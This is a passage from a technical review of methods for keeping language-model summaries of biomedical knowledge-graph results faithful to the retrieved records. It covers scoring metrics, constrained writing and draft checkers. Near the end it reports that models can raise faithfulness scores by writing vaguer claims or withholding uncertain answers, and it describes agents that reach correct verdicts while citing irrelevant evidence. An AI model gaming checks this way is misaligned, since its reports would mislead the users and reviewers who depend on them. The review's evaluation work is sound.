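The rate is the average weight. If 60 of 100 answers come from queries, 20 are mixed and 20 come from memory, the rate is (60 + 10 + 0) / 100, or 0.70. Multiplying the rate by F1 gives a second score, Faithful-F1, which is meant to reward answers that are both correct and grounded.

On a set of complex questions about Freebase, a graph of general facts, GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 of 35.2% without the graph. Its Knowledge Grounded Rate and Faithful-F1 were both 0. An earlier graph agent, PoG, had an F1 of 42.2% and a Knowledge Grounded Rate of 37.1%. The new system raised these to 57.8% and 69.1%, largely because it used the graph to check conditions in the question, such as a director's nationality, that earlier agents left to the model's memory.

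Because Faithful-F1 multiplies two averages, it doesn't show whether the correct answers are the ones that came from the graph. Suppose a system answers ten questions, getting five right from memory and five wrong from the graph. Its F1 and its Knowledge Grounded Rate are both 0.5, so its Faithful-F1 is 0.25, even though none of its correct answers came from the graph. A system whose five correct answers all came from the graph could get the same score. Multiplying each answer's F1 by its weight before averaging would give the first system 0 and the second 0.5.

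The Knowledge Grounded Rate also applies to the whole answer rather than to each claim. The agent in the invented example ran a real query and received real records, so its draft would get at least half marks despite containing four unsupported claims. For summaries, the rate is best treated as a measure of whether the agent used the graph at all.

### Correct verdicts with irrelevant citations

An agent can also reach the right answer but support it with the wrong evidence. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit published in November, documents this. The agents searched a collection of paper abstracts, read some of them, and decided whether the evidence supported or refuted a scientific claim. Each agent had to cite the sentences behind its verdict.

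The researchers tested whether small numerical errors in a search tool would change what an agent did. They saved search scores from faulty graphics processors along with correct scores for the same searches, then gave each set to the same agent. One claim was that reactive oxygen species (chemically reactive molecules that can damage cells) activate a protein called FoxO3a when neurons die. With the correct scores, Gemma 3 4B cited a sentence about these molecules and the recycling of cell parts. With the faulty scores, it cited one about how the molecules help cells sense the size of microbes. Neither sentence supports the claim, yet the agent answered "support" both times, which the benchmark counts as correct.

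The same thing happened in five combinations of a claim and a set of faulty scores, across three claims. The agent changed its citations but kept its correct verdict, and neither the original nor the new citations included the sentences that the benchmark's annotators had marked as evidence. A score based on verdicts alone would have given all these runs full marks.

The audit can't show how common this is. Yi and colleagues chose their 27 combinations because the faulty scores had changed the top search results, and the combinations covered only 11 claims. When they repeated the experiment in eight more batches, only two claims had citation changes that recurred every time. In a larger set chosen without regard to the search results, faulty scores changed the citations in 5 of 382 cases, while repeating the run with correct scores changed them in 8. Both models were also small, with about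 4 billion parameters each.

In another part of the audit, the researchers hid the titles and abstracts under a simpler prompt, and both models answered "not enough information" every time. They needed the text to reach a verdict, even if they didn't always cite the part that justified it. This makes answering from memory a less likely general explanation for correct verdicts with poor citations.

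For graph summaries, the solution is to score citations separately, as the share of cited records that support the sentence that cites them. Checking only that the records exist would wrongly accept R1 and R2 as citations for claim 3.

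## Writing the summary from the records

Measuring faithfulness finds unsupported claims after the model has written them. Other methods try to prevent such claims by controlling what the model reads or limiting what it can write. The table lists six of these methods, roughly from loosest to strictest.

| Method | What the model receives | What it writes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
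| Records in the prompt | Records rewritten as sentences | Free prose | Every kind of error |
| Typed evidence package | Records sorted into named fields | Free prose | Strengthened claims, omissions |
| Record identifiers | Numbered records | Prose with an identifier after each claim | A real record beside a claim it doesn't support |
| Symbolic references | Records with named fields | Prose with placeholders for names and values | The words between the placeholders |
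| Fixed templates | At most, a choice of records to report | No prose | Poor selection, a faulty template |
| Decoding restricted to paths | A set of paths from the graph | A path from that set, then free prose | The prose after the path |

### Records in the prompt

The loosest method puts the records in the prompt with the user's question. Soman and colleagues did this with SPOKE in 2024, in a system called KG-RAG (knowledge-graph retrieval-augmented generation).

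KG-RAG removes much of the weaker evidence before the model sees it. It drops gene–disease edges that come from text mining and treatment edges below clinical phase 3. It then ranks the remaining sentences by similarity to the question and keeps those in roughly the top quarter that also pass a minimum score. In the invented example, the first filter would remove R2 and with it the basis for claims 2 and 3. The user would also not learn that a paper had linked Gene B to the disease.

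The test used 311 true/false questions and 306 multiple-choice questions:

| Model | True/false, no records | True/false, with records | Multiple choice, no records | Multiple choice, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 94% | 31% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 95% | 63% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 95% | 68% | 74% |

When given the records, GPT-4 scored five points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the multiple-choice questions. Soman and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 follows supplied text more closely. They report a tiny p-value for the difference, but they calculated it from 1,000 resamples of the same questions. Enough resampling makes almost any difference look significant, so this one may be due to chance.

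A later system, BTE-RAG, retrieves records through BioThings Explorer, which queries 61 biomedical data services rather than a single graph and returns the results as edges. In *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, Joy and Su (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 798 questions about which gene best explains how a drug affects a disease. Adding the records raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.8% and GPT-4o's from 69.8% to 78.6%.

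The records also introduced errors. For GPT-4o, they corrected 119 wrong answers but turned 49 right answers wrong, about 9% of those it had originally got right. For GPT-4o mini, they corrected 245 and turned 47 wrong. Joy and Su examined the answers that the smaller model got wrong in this way across all their benchmarks. In most cases, either the relevant entity was buried among many less specific ones or the graph lacked the necessary edge.

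The benefit varied by question type. On 201 questions about which metabolite a drug affects, GPT-4o's near-exact answers rose from 30 to 53. On 842 questions about which drug treats a disease through a given biological process, they rose only from 129 to 144, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

Both studies mainly measure whether the answer is right. As in Canedo's tests, an unsupported sentence after a correct answer wouldn't affect the score. BTE-RAG also prompts the model to return a short structured answer with no explanation, so there is no prose where such a sentence could appear. An instruction to use only the provided facts can reduce additions from memory, but the verbs in a summary still come from the model.

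### Typed evidence packages

A typed evidence package sorts the records into named fields before the model writes. *BioInsight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a disease and a table of proteins associated with it. For each biological pathway, the package has separate fields for the proteins involved, their statistics, the supporting papers and any uncertainty. If the search finds no relevant paper, the citation field stays empty and the system marks the explanation as exploratory.

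BioInsight uses separate agents to plan, search, reason, write a report and build an interactive dashboard. To test whether the separate agents were necessary, the researchers also gave the same package to GPT-5.5 alone. They compared the outputs for five diseases with a reference list of proteins, pathways, papers, protein interactions and drug links. The "raw" pipelines in the table didn't receive the package.

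| System and output | Unsupported entities | Unsupported relations | Pathways omitted | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, raw, report | 34.5% | 84.2% | 87.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5, raw, dashboard | 39.9% | 45.8% | 94.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.5, typed package, report | About 0% | About 0% | 27% | 25% |
| BioInsight, dashboard | 0% | 0% | 11% | 33% |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the package accounts for nearly all the reduction in unsupported material. The extra agents mostly helped preserve evidence, since BioInsight left out fewer pathways and covered more citations. Its citation coverage was still only a third.

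BioInsight's two zeros are less impressive than they look because they describe its dashboard, which can only display items from the package. The comparison doesn't include BioInsight's written report, so the best evidence about prose is the GPT-5.5 report, which also had almost no unsupported entities or relations.

That result is encouraging, but the reference only records which items are linked. It doesn't specify how strongly a sentence may describe the link, so a report that used "causes" instead of "associated with" would probably still pass.

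The expert ratings also support BioInsight less than Wang and colleagues suggest. They write that experts favoured it for traceability, meaning how easily a reader can follow a claim back to its evidence. But in the scores they print for four of the diseases, GPT-5.5 with search was ahead on three and tied on the fourth.

### Record identifiers

A developer can also require an identifier after every claim. Here is the invented summary with identifiers added:

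> Drug A inhibits Gene B (R1). Gene B causes Disease C (R2), and Drug A treats the disease (R1, R2). Drug D was studied in a trial for Disease C (R3).

Claims 5 and 6 no longer appear. No record mentions Gene E, so the model would have to leave a claim about that gene without an identifier or invent one, such as R4, and software can detect both. No single record could support the claim "No other drugs are linked to it" either.

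Claims 2 and 3 remain, and their identifiers are valid:

| Claim | Does the record exist? | Does it mention the right entities? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A inhibits Gene B (R1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gene B causes Disease C (R2) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drug A treats Disease C (R1, R2) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drug D was studied in a trial for Disease C (R3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

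A program that checks only the first two columns would pass the whole summary. A supported version would be:

> Drug A inhibits Gene B (R1). One text-mined record associates Gene B with Disease C (R2). Drug D was studied in a trial for Disease C (R3). The tool showed 3 of the 40 matching rows (Q1).

Q1 identifies the query, whose log and row count are the source for the last sentence.

### Scoring the authority of a source

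DrugClaw, an agent that answers questions about drugs, records each item of evidence with its source, its location in that source, an exact snippet, the claim it is meant to support and a confidence score. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from BioInsight's) reports tests of the agent on DrugAudit, a set of 3,772 questions built from drug databases.

DrugAudit scores the authority of each cited source:

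| Weight | Kind of source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Regulatory or peer-reviewed primary source | FDA drug labels, FAERS, ChEMBL, PubMed |
| 0.7 | Curated knowledge base | DrugBank, Open Targets, PharmGKB |
| 0.5 | Secondary collection | DrugCentral, SIDER, LiverTox |

The primary-source rate for an answer is the average weight of its recognised citations. An answer that cites an FDA label, DrugBank and SIDER scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.73. A separate score measures whether the agent cited the expected source or one that the benchmark treats as upstream of it, such as FAERS for a question built from SIDER.

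DrugClaw's primary-source rate was 0.918. The best competing system, GPT-5-mini answering without any tools, scored 0.817, so a model can apparently get most of this score by naming authoritative sources from memory.

A source's authority also depends on the claim it is cited for. FAERS collects reports of side effects that people suspect a drug caused. It is a primary source for the number of reports, but a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the side effect.

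DrugAudit has a "faithfulness rate" as well, on which DrugClaw scored 0.887 and the next-best system 0.828. The name is misleading for the purpose here. A citation passes if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its source is one that the benchmark expects, or is upstream of one
- its snippet shares at least two significant words with an expected snippet
- its snippet shares at least two significant words with the expected answer.

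None of them tests whether the agent's claim follows from the record. If the expected answer were "Drug A treats Disease C", a snippet reading "Drug A failed in Disease C" would pass on shared words alone.

Model judges separately scored whether the answers were correct, and DrugClaw led on that score too. However, 47% of the main judge's verdicts on DrugClaw's graph-based mode were unreadable, and the researchers left those answers out of the score.

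### References that software fills in

With identifiers, the model still types the names and numbers itself. Symbolic references transfer that job to software. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, call their version SymGen. The model receives data with named fields and writes a field's name wherever a value should go. A program then replaces each name with the stored value. In simplified notation, claim 1 could look like this:

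```
{R1.subject} inhibits {R1.object}.
```

The program turns this into "Drug A inhibits Gene B." The model can't misspell the drug or substitute a different gene here, because it never writes either name. If the model refers to a field that doesn't exist, the reader sees "undefined", which is much easier to notice than a plausible made-up value.

But the model still writes "inhibits". Nothing stops it from producing this:

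```
{R2.subject} causes {R2.object}.
```

Both references are correct, and the finished sentence is claim 2. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe such text as verifiable but incorrect. For graph summaries, a developer could close much of the gap by making the predicate a reference as well:

```
{R2.subject} {R2.predicate} {R2.object}.
```

This produces "Gene B is associated with Disease C." The model could still add "and therefore Drug A treats it" in ordinary words, so the software would also have to restrict or flag text outside the references.

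Most of the evidence for SymGen comes from summaries of basketball games. In 20 summaries, the researchers judged more than 99.5% of the references correct in context. A simpler program that searched the finished text for matching values was right less than half the time, because many fields in a table hold the same number. Dozens of records in a graph result can also share a gene name or a score, so it is safer to create the references during writing than to add them later.

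Correct references didn't help readers catch more errors in a test of SymGen, which lets them hover over a number to see where it came from. Sixty participants checked game summaries, some of which contained a number from the wrong field. With SymGen, they finished about 20% faster and felt slightly more confident. MIT News' *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (2024) also warns that a model could cite the wrong variable without the reader noticing.

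Another test had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of famous scientists from altered facts, to see whether it would keep to the data. A model then answered questions from the finished text. With two examples in the prompt, the answers matched the data 78.6% of the time with SymGen and 79.3% without it. Some mismatches came from omitted facts, so these figures don't show exactly how often GPT-3.5 used remembered facts instead of the data. They do suggest that placeholders offer no protection when a model omits a fact or avoids stating it directly.

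### Fixed templates

If the model's verbs are the problem, a developer can write the sentences in advance. A template is a sentence with gaps for the values in a record, and software chooses one according to the predicate and the type of evidence. These would cover the invented results:

| Result | Sentence produced |
|---|---|
| R1, curated "inhibits" | Drug A inhibits Gene B (curated record). |
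| R2, text-mined "associated with" | One text-mined record, with a score of 0.31, associates Gene B with Disease C. |
| R3, "studied in a trial for" | Drug D was studied in a trial for Disease C. The record gives no outcome. |
| 3 of 40 rows shown | This summary covers 3 of 40 matching rows. |

When a summary is written by filling templates from the records, every sentence is supported, and no model can strengthen the claims. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues agree that carefully designed templates can guarantee this, but object that templates take a lot of manual work, suit only one subject and may sound robotic.

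Writing templates for a graph may be manageable because the number needed depends on how many edge types the graph has, not how many edges. The version of SPOKE used for KG-RAG had 160 million edges but only 91 edge types. Qualifiers and evidence types would add variants, but a small team could still write and review them all.

However, templates can also be badly written. The "Found 20 document(s)" message that Jeffries studied was a template, and it often misled agents. A person also has to decide how to handle a result with 4,000 records. A model could choose the 20 most relevant records and leave the wording to templates, but its choice could still mislead, for instance by leaving out every contraindication.

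Templates can't explain why a result matters or propose a hypothesis. A practical compromise is to use templates for the findings and let the model write a separate, labelled interpretation. Unsupported claims could then appear only in the interpretation, which readers know to treat with caution.

### Decoding restricted to graph paths

Another approach lets the model write the text but blocks any word that would lead to a statement not in the graph. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the paths a model writes before it answers a question.

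Their system collects every path within two hops of the entities in the question. It writes each path as text, splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and stores them in a prefix tree. A prefix tree merges the shared beginnings of paths, so the system can quickly look up which tokens may come next. At each step, the system keeps the model's probability for each token that continues a stored path and sets all other probabilities to 0.

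Suppose the tree contains the path from Drug A through Gene B to Disease C. After "Drug A inhibits Gene B", the model can write "is associated with" but not "causes", which has a probability of zero. The model therefore cannot replace a predicate with a stronger one within the path.

The restriction ends when the path is complete, and the model then writes a candidate answer freely. A second, larger model reads ten paths with their candidate answers and writes the final answer, also without restriction. The system could therefore produce a valid path from Drug A to Disease C and follow it with "Drug A treats Disease C," even if the path doesn't support that claim.

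Combining two real edges can easily lead to an unsupported claim. In an example from Luo and colleagues, Alice is married to Bob and Bob is Charlie's father, so they write that Alice could be Charlie's mother. Even if both edges are real, Alice could also be his stepmother.

They report that 100% of paths were faithful on two sets of questions about Freebase. When they removed the restriction, 48.1% were faithful on the harder set. They count only paths that led to correct answers, but the restriction guarantees 100% whichever paths they count. The 48.1% is more informative, because removing the restriction hardly changed the share of questions answered correctly. In one unrestricted run, the model wrote that a football player was born in Tampa and then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama".

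Developers can't drop the unrestricted final step without losing accuracy. On the easier set, removing the second model lowered F1 from 73.2% to 57.0%. The first model also needed training on graph paths.

The gains were smaller in medicine. With a medical graph, accuracy on MedQA rose from 64% to 66% for ChatGPT and from 75% to 79% for GPT-4o mini. Luo and colleagues suggest that medical graphs require more specialised knowledge. Another possible problem is that the model has to write one of the paths in the tree even if all of them are irrelevant, because the restriction gives it no way to report this.

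### An agent described as "hallucination-free"

OrchestRA is a team of agents for designing drugs. Its Biologist Agent searches a graph for proteins that a drug might target. Suzuki, Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) call this search "hallucination-free" in *Democratizing Drug Discovery with an Orchestrated, Knowledge-Driven Multi-Agent Team*. They argue that restricting it to a curated graph "logically precludes the generation of baseless responses".

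Suzuki and colleagues' evidence for this is a case study of pancreatic cancer. When asked for proteins associated with the disease, the agent used direct edges to rank well-known ones such as KRAS. When asked for candidates without approved drugs, it found PALLD through an inherited form of the disease. The case study shows that the agent can find plausible targets. It doesn't show that the agent never invents claims, since Suzuki and colleagues report no count of unsupported claims and no comparison with another way of writing the answer.

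A traceable query lets someone check where the records came from. The agent's published workflow still leaves room for errors at several steps:

| What the agent does | Error that remains possible |
|---|---|
| Expands a name into synonyms and subtypes, then matches nodes | Records for the wrong gene or disease |
| Retries with looser limits on edges if a query finds nothing | Records for a different relation from the one requested |
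| Selects targets that have no edge to a drug | Treating a missing edge as proof that no drug exists |
| Has GPT-4o filter and rank candidates by relevance, validity and novelty | Judgements from memory |
| Writes a free-text summary | Strengthened predicates, joined paths and additions |

The records may also be wrong. Suzuki and colleagues describe the graph's more than 13.9 million edges as verified by physicians and pharmacists. At ten seconds per edge, reading them would take about 38,600 hours, or 19 years of full-time work for one person. The team presumably checked rules, conflicts or samples instead.

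The paper's main example, a search for a diabetes drug, raises a more serious question. The agent proposed the protein HNF1B as a target. Suzuki and colleagues explain that people with only one working copy of its gene can develop a form of diabetes, so the problem is too little of the protein's activity. Other agents then designed a molecule to bind to HNF1B. The results section doesn't settle whether the molecule would inhibit or stabilise the protein, but the discussion argues that it probably blocks the protein from binding DNA.

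If so, the drug would further reduce an activity that is already low in these patients, and could worsen their diabetes. The link between HNF1B and diabetes is real, and a user could trace it to its record, but inferring a treatment from that link has the same gap as claim 3.

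## Checking the draft before the reader sees it

Unsupported claims can get into a draft whenever a model chooses any of the words, so some systems check and repair the draft before anyone reads it. A program splits the text into claims and looks each one up. It keeps the claims that pass, and corrects, labels or deletes the rest. It then checks the revised draft, because revision can introduce new errors.

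### The loop on three claims

Here is the loop applied to three claims from the invented summary:

| Claim | What the lookup finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Gene B causes Disease C | R2, whose predicate is "associated with" | Correct it: "One text-mined record associates Gene B with Disease C." |
| 3. Drug A treats Disease C | No such edge, only the path through Gene B | Label it as a hypothesis or delete it |
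| 5. Gene E also contributes to Disease C | No record that mentions Gene E | Query the graph for Gene E, then cite the new record, label the claim as background or delete it |

If the checker searches the whole graph instead of the records the agent received, it may find Gene E and pass claim 5 unchanged, leaving the reader without a record for that claim.

*AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs much of this loop on graph results. The agent answers questions about weight-loss and diabetes drugs such as Ozempic, using a graph of 385,790 edges that a language model extracted from Reddit posts and WebMD reviews. It has to tag every number in its answer with the row of tool output the number came from. Ordinary code then checks the numbers, quotes and comparisons against the tool outputs and the original posts. The agent can revise a failed answer up to twice,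 and if the answer still fails, the system marks it as unverified.

Using code to check the draft's numbers and quotes against the graph tests faithfulness directly, and it rejects a number that is plausible but wrong. Verbs are harder to check. The agent has rules for some of them. It must report shares of posts instead of risks, and it can call two shares different only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. But if the agent broke the rules and wrote "Wegovy causes fatigue", the sentence might pass because it contains no number or quote. The check also can't find errors in the graph. On a sample of Reddit posts, 88% of the side effects that the model extracted were correct.

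### Retrieved records or outside knowledge

Checking a claim against the records retrieved for the answer tests whether the answer is faithful to them, while checking it against any other source tests whether the claim is likely to be true. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a system that does both and keeps the results separate. It splits a biomedical answer into triples and compares each one with the text retrieved for that answer and with a large graph that software built from papers, patents and clinical trials.

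A triple can have support from only the text, only the graph, both or neither, and the system flags contradictions separately. If the graph held an edge for Gene E, claim 5 would get the label "Supported by KG Only", which accurately describes a claim that may be true but didn't come from the retrieved evidence. TripleCheck never edits the answer, so the reader decides what to do.

González and colleagues tested TripleCheck on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that annotators labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Its F1 was 0.70, higher than two of the four entailment models in the same comparison, but the best of the four, a much simpler system, scored 0.79. About 10% of the claims that SciFact labels as unsupported or contradicted were supported only by the graph. One of these, that vitamin B12 deficiency raises homocysteine levels, is well established but wasn't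 in the supplied abstract.

The published examples also show how splitting an answer into triples can hide an error. The system turned "DMRT1 is a sex-determining gene" into "DMRT1, associated with, sex determination". If it did the same to claim 2, the triple would match R2 and the overstated sentence would pass. In another example, a protein represses RhoA "in response to SRC activation". The system dropped that condition and created a separate claim that SRC activation induces the protein.

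One biomedical researcher reviewed 30 of the results and found the breakdown clearer than a verdict on the whole answer. When only the graph supported a claim, the researcher assumed retrieval had missed something and considered the graph more objective. That trust could be misplaced, because software extracted the graph's relations from text. González and colleagues haven't yet run a full user study.

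*KGARevion* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also has a checking step, but it comes before the model writes an answer. The model first writes, from memory, triples that might help with a medical question. A version of the model trained on a biomedical graph then judges each triple true or false. The system revises the rejected triples, reviews them again, and answers from those that pass.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven sets of multiple-choice questions in the paper:

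| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.9% | 51.9% |
| With triples from memory, not reviewed | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| With triples reviewed | 51.7% | 52.7% |
| With triples reviewed and revised once | 55.6% | 58.3% |

Unreviewed triples made the answers slightly worse. Review added about 3 points, and revision added another 4 to 6. Su and colleagues attribute an average gain of 9% to review, but the averages here suggest that much of that gain came from revision. With GPT-4 Turbo, the whole system gained only 2%.

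The system doesn't test faithfulness, because it retrieves no records for the answer and never compares the final answer with the approved triples. The reviewer predicts whether a triple is correct from what it learned about the graph, without looking up the edge. If the graph lacks one of the entities, the system keeps the triple because the graph may be incomplete. This keeps new findings from being rejected, but a triple about a drug the model invented would also pass.

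GeneAgent, from the US National Library of Medicine, also checks against outside knowledge, but it retrieves that knowledge from databases. A user supplies a list of genes, and GPT-4 proposes a name for the biological process they share and explains its choice. The system then extracts claims, queries up to 18 databases about the genes, and has GPT-4 decide whether the results support each claim. It revises the name and explanation accordingly.

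Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets, and it produced 15,903 claims. Of the claims it could check, 84% were supported, 1% were partially supported, 8% were refuted and 7% received no clear verdict. Claims without full support appeared in 794 gene sets, and the system revised its output for 703 of those sets. Its final gene-set names were closer to the reference names than GPT-4's were, but often only slightly. On the largest group of gene sets, average similarity was 0.705, compared with 0.689 for GPT-4.

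Human reviewers examined GeneAgent's verdicts on 132 claims from ten gene sets and judged 122 (92%) correct. They compared each verdict with the evidence GeneAgent had found, so a verdict could count as correct even if that evidence was incomplete. Elsewhere, the system rejected some accurate names because its databases didn't cover them, and approved some poor ones after consulting the wrong database.

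### When the graph has no matching edge

GeneAgent's wrongly rejected names show the main difficulty with checking against a graph. Under the open-world reading, a missing edge doesn't make a claim false, so a checker that treats it as a contradiction will reject true claims. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of outside knowledge in the same checker. DRKG, a drug-repurposing graph, covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, and BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. The checker marked 34.2% of claims as contradicted with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal.

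Coverage may not explain the whole difference, because the two sources also needed different scoring formulas. The effect also varied between models. For Meditron3-8B's answers, the rate was 14.6% when the checker used only retrieved text, 27.3% with DRKG and 15.7% with BioPortal. For Med-Qwen2-7B, DRKG halved the rate.

Ji and colleagues therefore use the graph to change a verdict only when the retrieved text strongly supports a claim and the graph gives it a very low score. This rule caught the dangerous claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, which the text had seemed to support. Among claims whose verdict the graph could change, agreement with human judges rose from 63.4% to 69.8%. The rule makes false contradictions less common, but they can still occur because a missing edge can also produce a low score.

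Adding papers to the graph fills some of the gaps. *Toward Reliable Biomedical Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces TruthHypo, a benchmark in which models predict how two entities are related. The correct answers come from papers published in 2024 or later, while the supplied evidence predates 2023. A checker called KnowHD splits the model's reasoning into claims and reports the share that the older evidence supports.

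When GPT-4o-mini made predictions about chemicals and genes from memory, KnowHD found support for 45% of the claims using the graph alone, 67% using papers alone and 74% using both. Papers supported roughly half of the claims that the graph didn't, so deleting every claim without a matching edge in the graph would have removed many that the literature supports.

Even well-supported claims can be wrong. When the model had both kinds of evidence, 61.0% of its predictions about chemicals and genes were correct, rising to 72.8% among the best-supported ones, those with scores above 80%. In a separate test with free-form hypotheses, experts preferred the better-supported one in 59% of 54 pairs. Xiong and colleagues report this as significant, but their calculation seems to count each pair twice. If each pair is counted once, the result could be due to chance.

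FAITH, the fact-checker that Zhou and colleagues built, avoids some false contradictions by leaving out claims whose entities it can't match. It often didn't give its lowest score to the claim that clinicians marked as the worst in an answer, but that claim was among its five lowest-scoring ones 83.6% of the time. FAITH may be more useful for deciding what a person should check first than for deleting claims automatically. Removing a fifth of the graph's nodes or adding false edges made it less accurate.

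Faithfulness is easier to check than truth because the checker needs only what the agent received. It can reject claim 5 as unsupported without implying that Gene E has no role in the disease. To do this, the checker needs a verdict for unsupported claims that is separate from its verdict for false ones. Feng and colleagues, for example, instructed their judge to return "unverifiable" when the evidence doesn't address a claim.

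### Discharge summaries and patient records

Hospital discharge summaries pose a similar problem, because they should report what is in one patient's records. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, convert those records into a small graph for each patient. For each sentence of the summary, a model retrieves related entries and grades the support:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
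| E1 | Explicit support | The records list the diagnosis |
| E2 | Indirect support | The summary mentions diabetes, and the patient takes metformin long term |
| E3 | No support | The summary mentions an operation that isn't in the records |
| E4 | Contradiction | The records give a different dose |

The test used 1,103 sentences about 50 patients. Another language model had inserted errors into some of them, such as changing pneumonia to tuberculosis. The best detector found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the contradictions it reported were real. Two simpler methods searched the records without a graph. Only about 50% of the inconsistencies they reported were real, but they looked for a wider range of inconsistencies.

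The detector did far worse on invented facts, with an F1 of 0.111. A detection apparently counts towards this score only if the detector also names the type of error correctly, so it may have noticed more invented facts than the score suggests. Ye and colleagues then ran it on summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical model, wrote about 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of them as invented facts. No doctor checked these flags, but if they are roughly right, the most common error in real summaries is the one the detector handled worst in testing.

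The distinction between E3 and E4 also applies to graph results, but the 90.9% probably doesn't. Claims 2, 3 and 5 would all be E3, since no record contradicts them. The detector also missed the word "severe" when the planted error changed "chest pain" to "severe chest pain", and a checker might miss a strengthened predicate in a similar way.

Summaries of graph results can be easier to check than summaries of patient documents, because a graph tool returns a fixed list of records. If the list is short, a checker can compare every claim with every record. A patient's treatment may appear in one document and be missing from another, which led the detector to flag a correct sentence about intravenous fluids.

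### False alarms and cost

A checker looks more precise in a test with many planted errors than it will be on summaries with fewer errors. CuraView's error generator rewrites 40% of suitable sentences by default. If 40% of the test sentences contained contradictions, the reported scores would mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 19% of the others. If only 5% of the sentences in the summaries contained contradictions, about one flag in five would be correct, and a loop that deleted every flagged sentence would mostly delete sentences without contradictions.

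Correcting flagged claims instead of deleting them limits the damage from false alarms, because a wrongly flagged finding is checked against the record again rather than lost. More rounds of revision don't reliably help. With Llama 3.1, KGARevion's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 48.3% after one round to 39.6% with a limit of two.

Checking also takes time and money. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, GPT-4.1 took 2.1 seconds and cost $0.02 per claim, while a group of small models took 0.3 seconds and cost $0.0004. Checking 20 claims one after another would therefore take 42 seconds and cost 40 cents with GPT-4.1, compared with 6 seconds and less than one cent with the small models. However, the small models were less reliable, with an F1 of only 41.3% for contradictions when measured against GPT-4.1's verdicts. GeneAgent made 19,273 database queries, or about 17 per gene set.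 For a graph summary, matching names, predicates and numbers with code costs almost nothing.

### When one model writes and checks

If the model that wrote claim 5 also checks it, it may approve the claim for the same reason it wrote it. Wang and colleagues warn that this kind of self-checking can lead to overconfidence, which is why GeneAgent consults databases. GPT-4 still interprets the database results, though, so the verdict isn't fully independent.

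In *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a model had to decide from a few lines of evidence whether two names in a biomedical graph referred to the same entity. It relied on how the names looked and what it already knew. Switching to another model may not help much if both models learned the same association in training.

Feng and colleagues used a judge instructed to ignore its own knowledge and return a short quote from the evidence with each verdict. Code can confirm that the quote appears in the evidence. No record mentions Gene E, so the judge would have no relevant text to quote in support of claim 5. For claim 2, the judge could quote R2 accurately and still misread "associated with" as "causes", so code should also compare the claim's predicate with the record's.

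### Vague and shorter answers

A model can also pass a check by making a vaguer claim. Almost any record would support "Gene B is related to Disease C", but that sentence tells the reader less than R2 does. In a real example from GeneAgent's results, the correct name for one gene set was "regulation of cardiac muscle hypertrophy in response to stress", and GeneAgent proposed "regulation of cellular response to stress". The proposed name leaves out the heart muscle, yet it was closer to the correct name than 98.9% of the alternatives were. Among names with moderately high similarity scores, 75% were closer to a broader term than to the correct one.

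Leaving out anything uncertain or refusing to answer also raises a score such as KnowHD's. Zhou and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MedQA by withholding the answers that FAITH scored lowest, but at the strictest setting they withheld half of all answers.

The remedy is to measure both faithfulness and coverage after each revision. Deleting claims 2, 3, 5 and 6 from the invented summary would raise its faithfulness from 33% to 100%, but its coverage would stay at 67% because no remaining claim would cover R2. Correcting claim 2 and deleting the other three would raise both scores to 100%.
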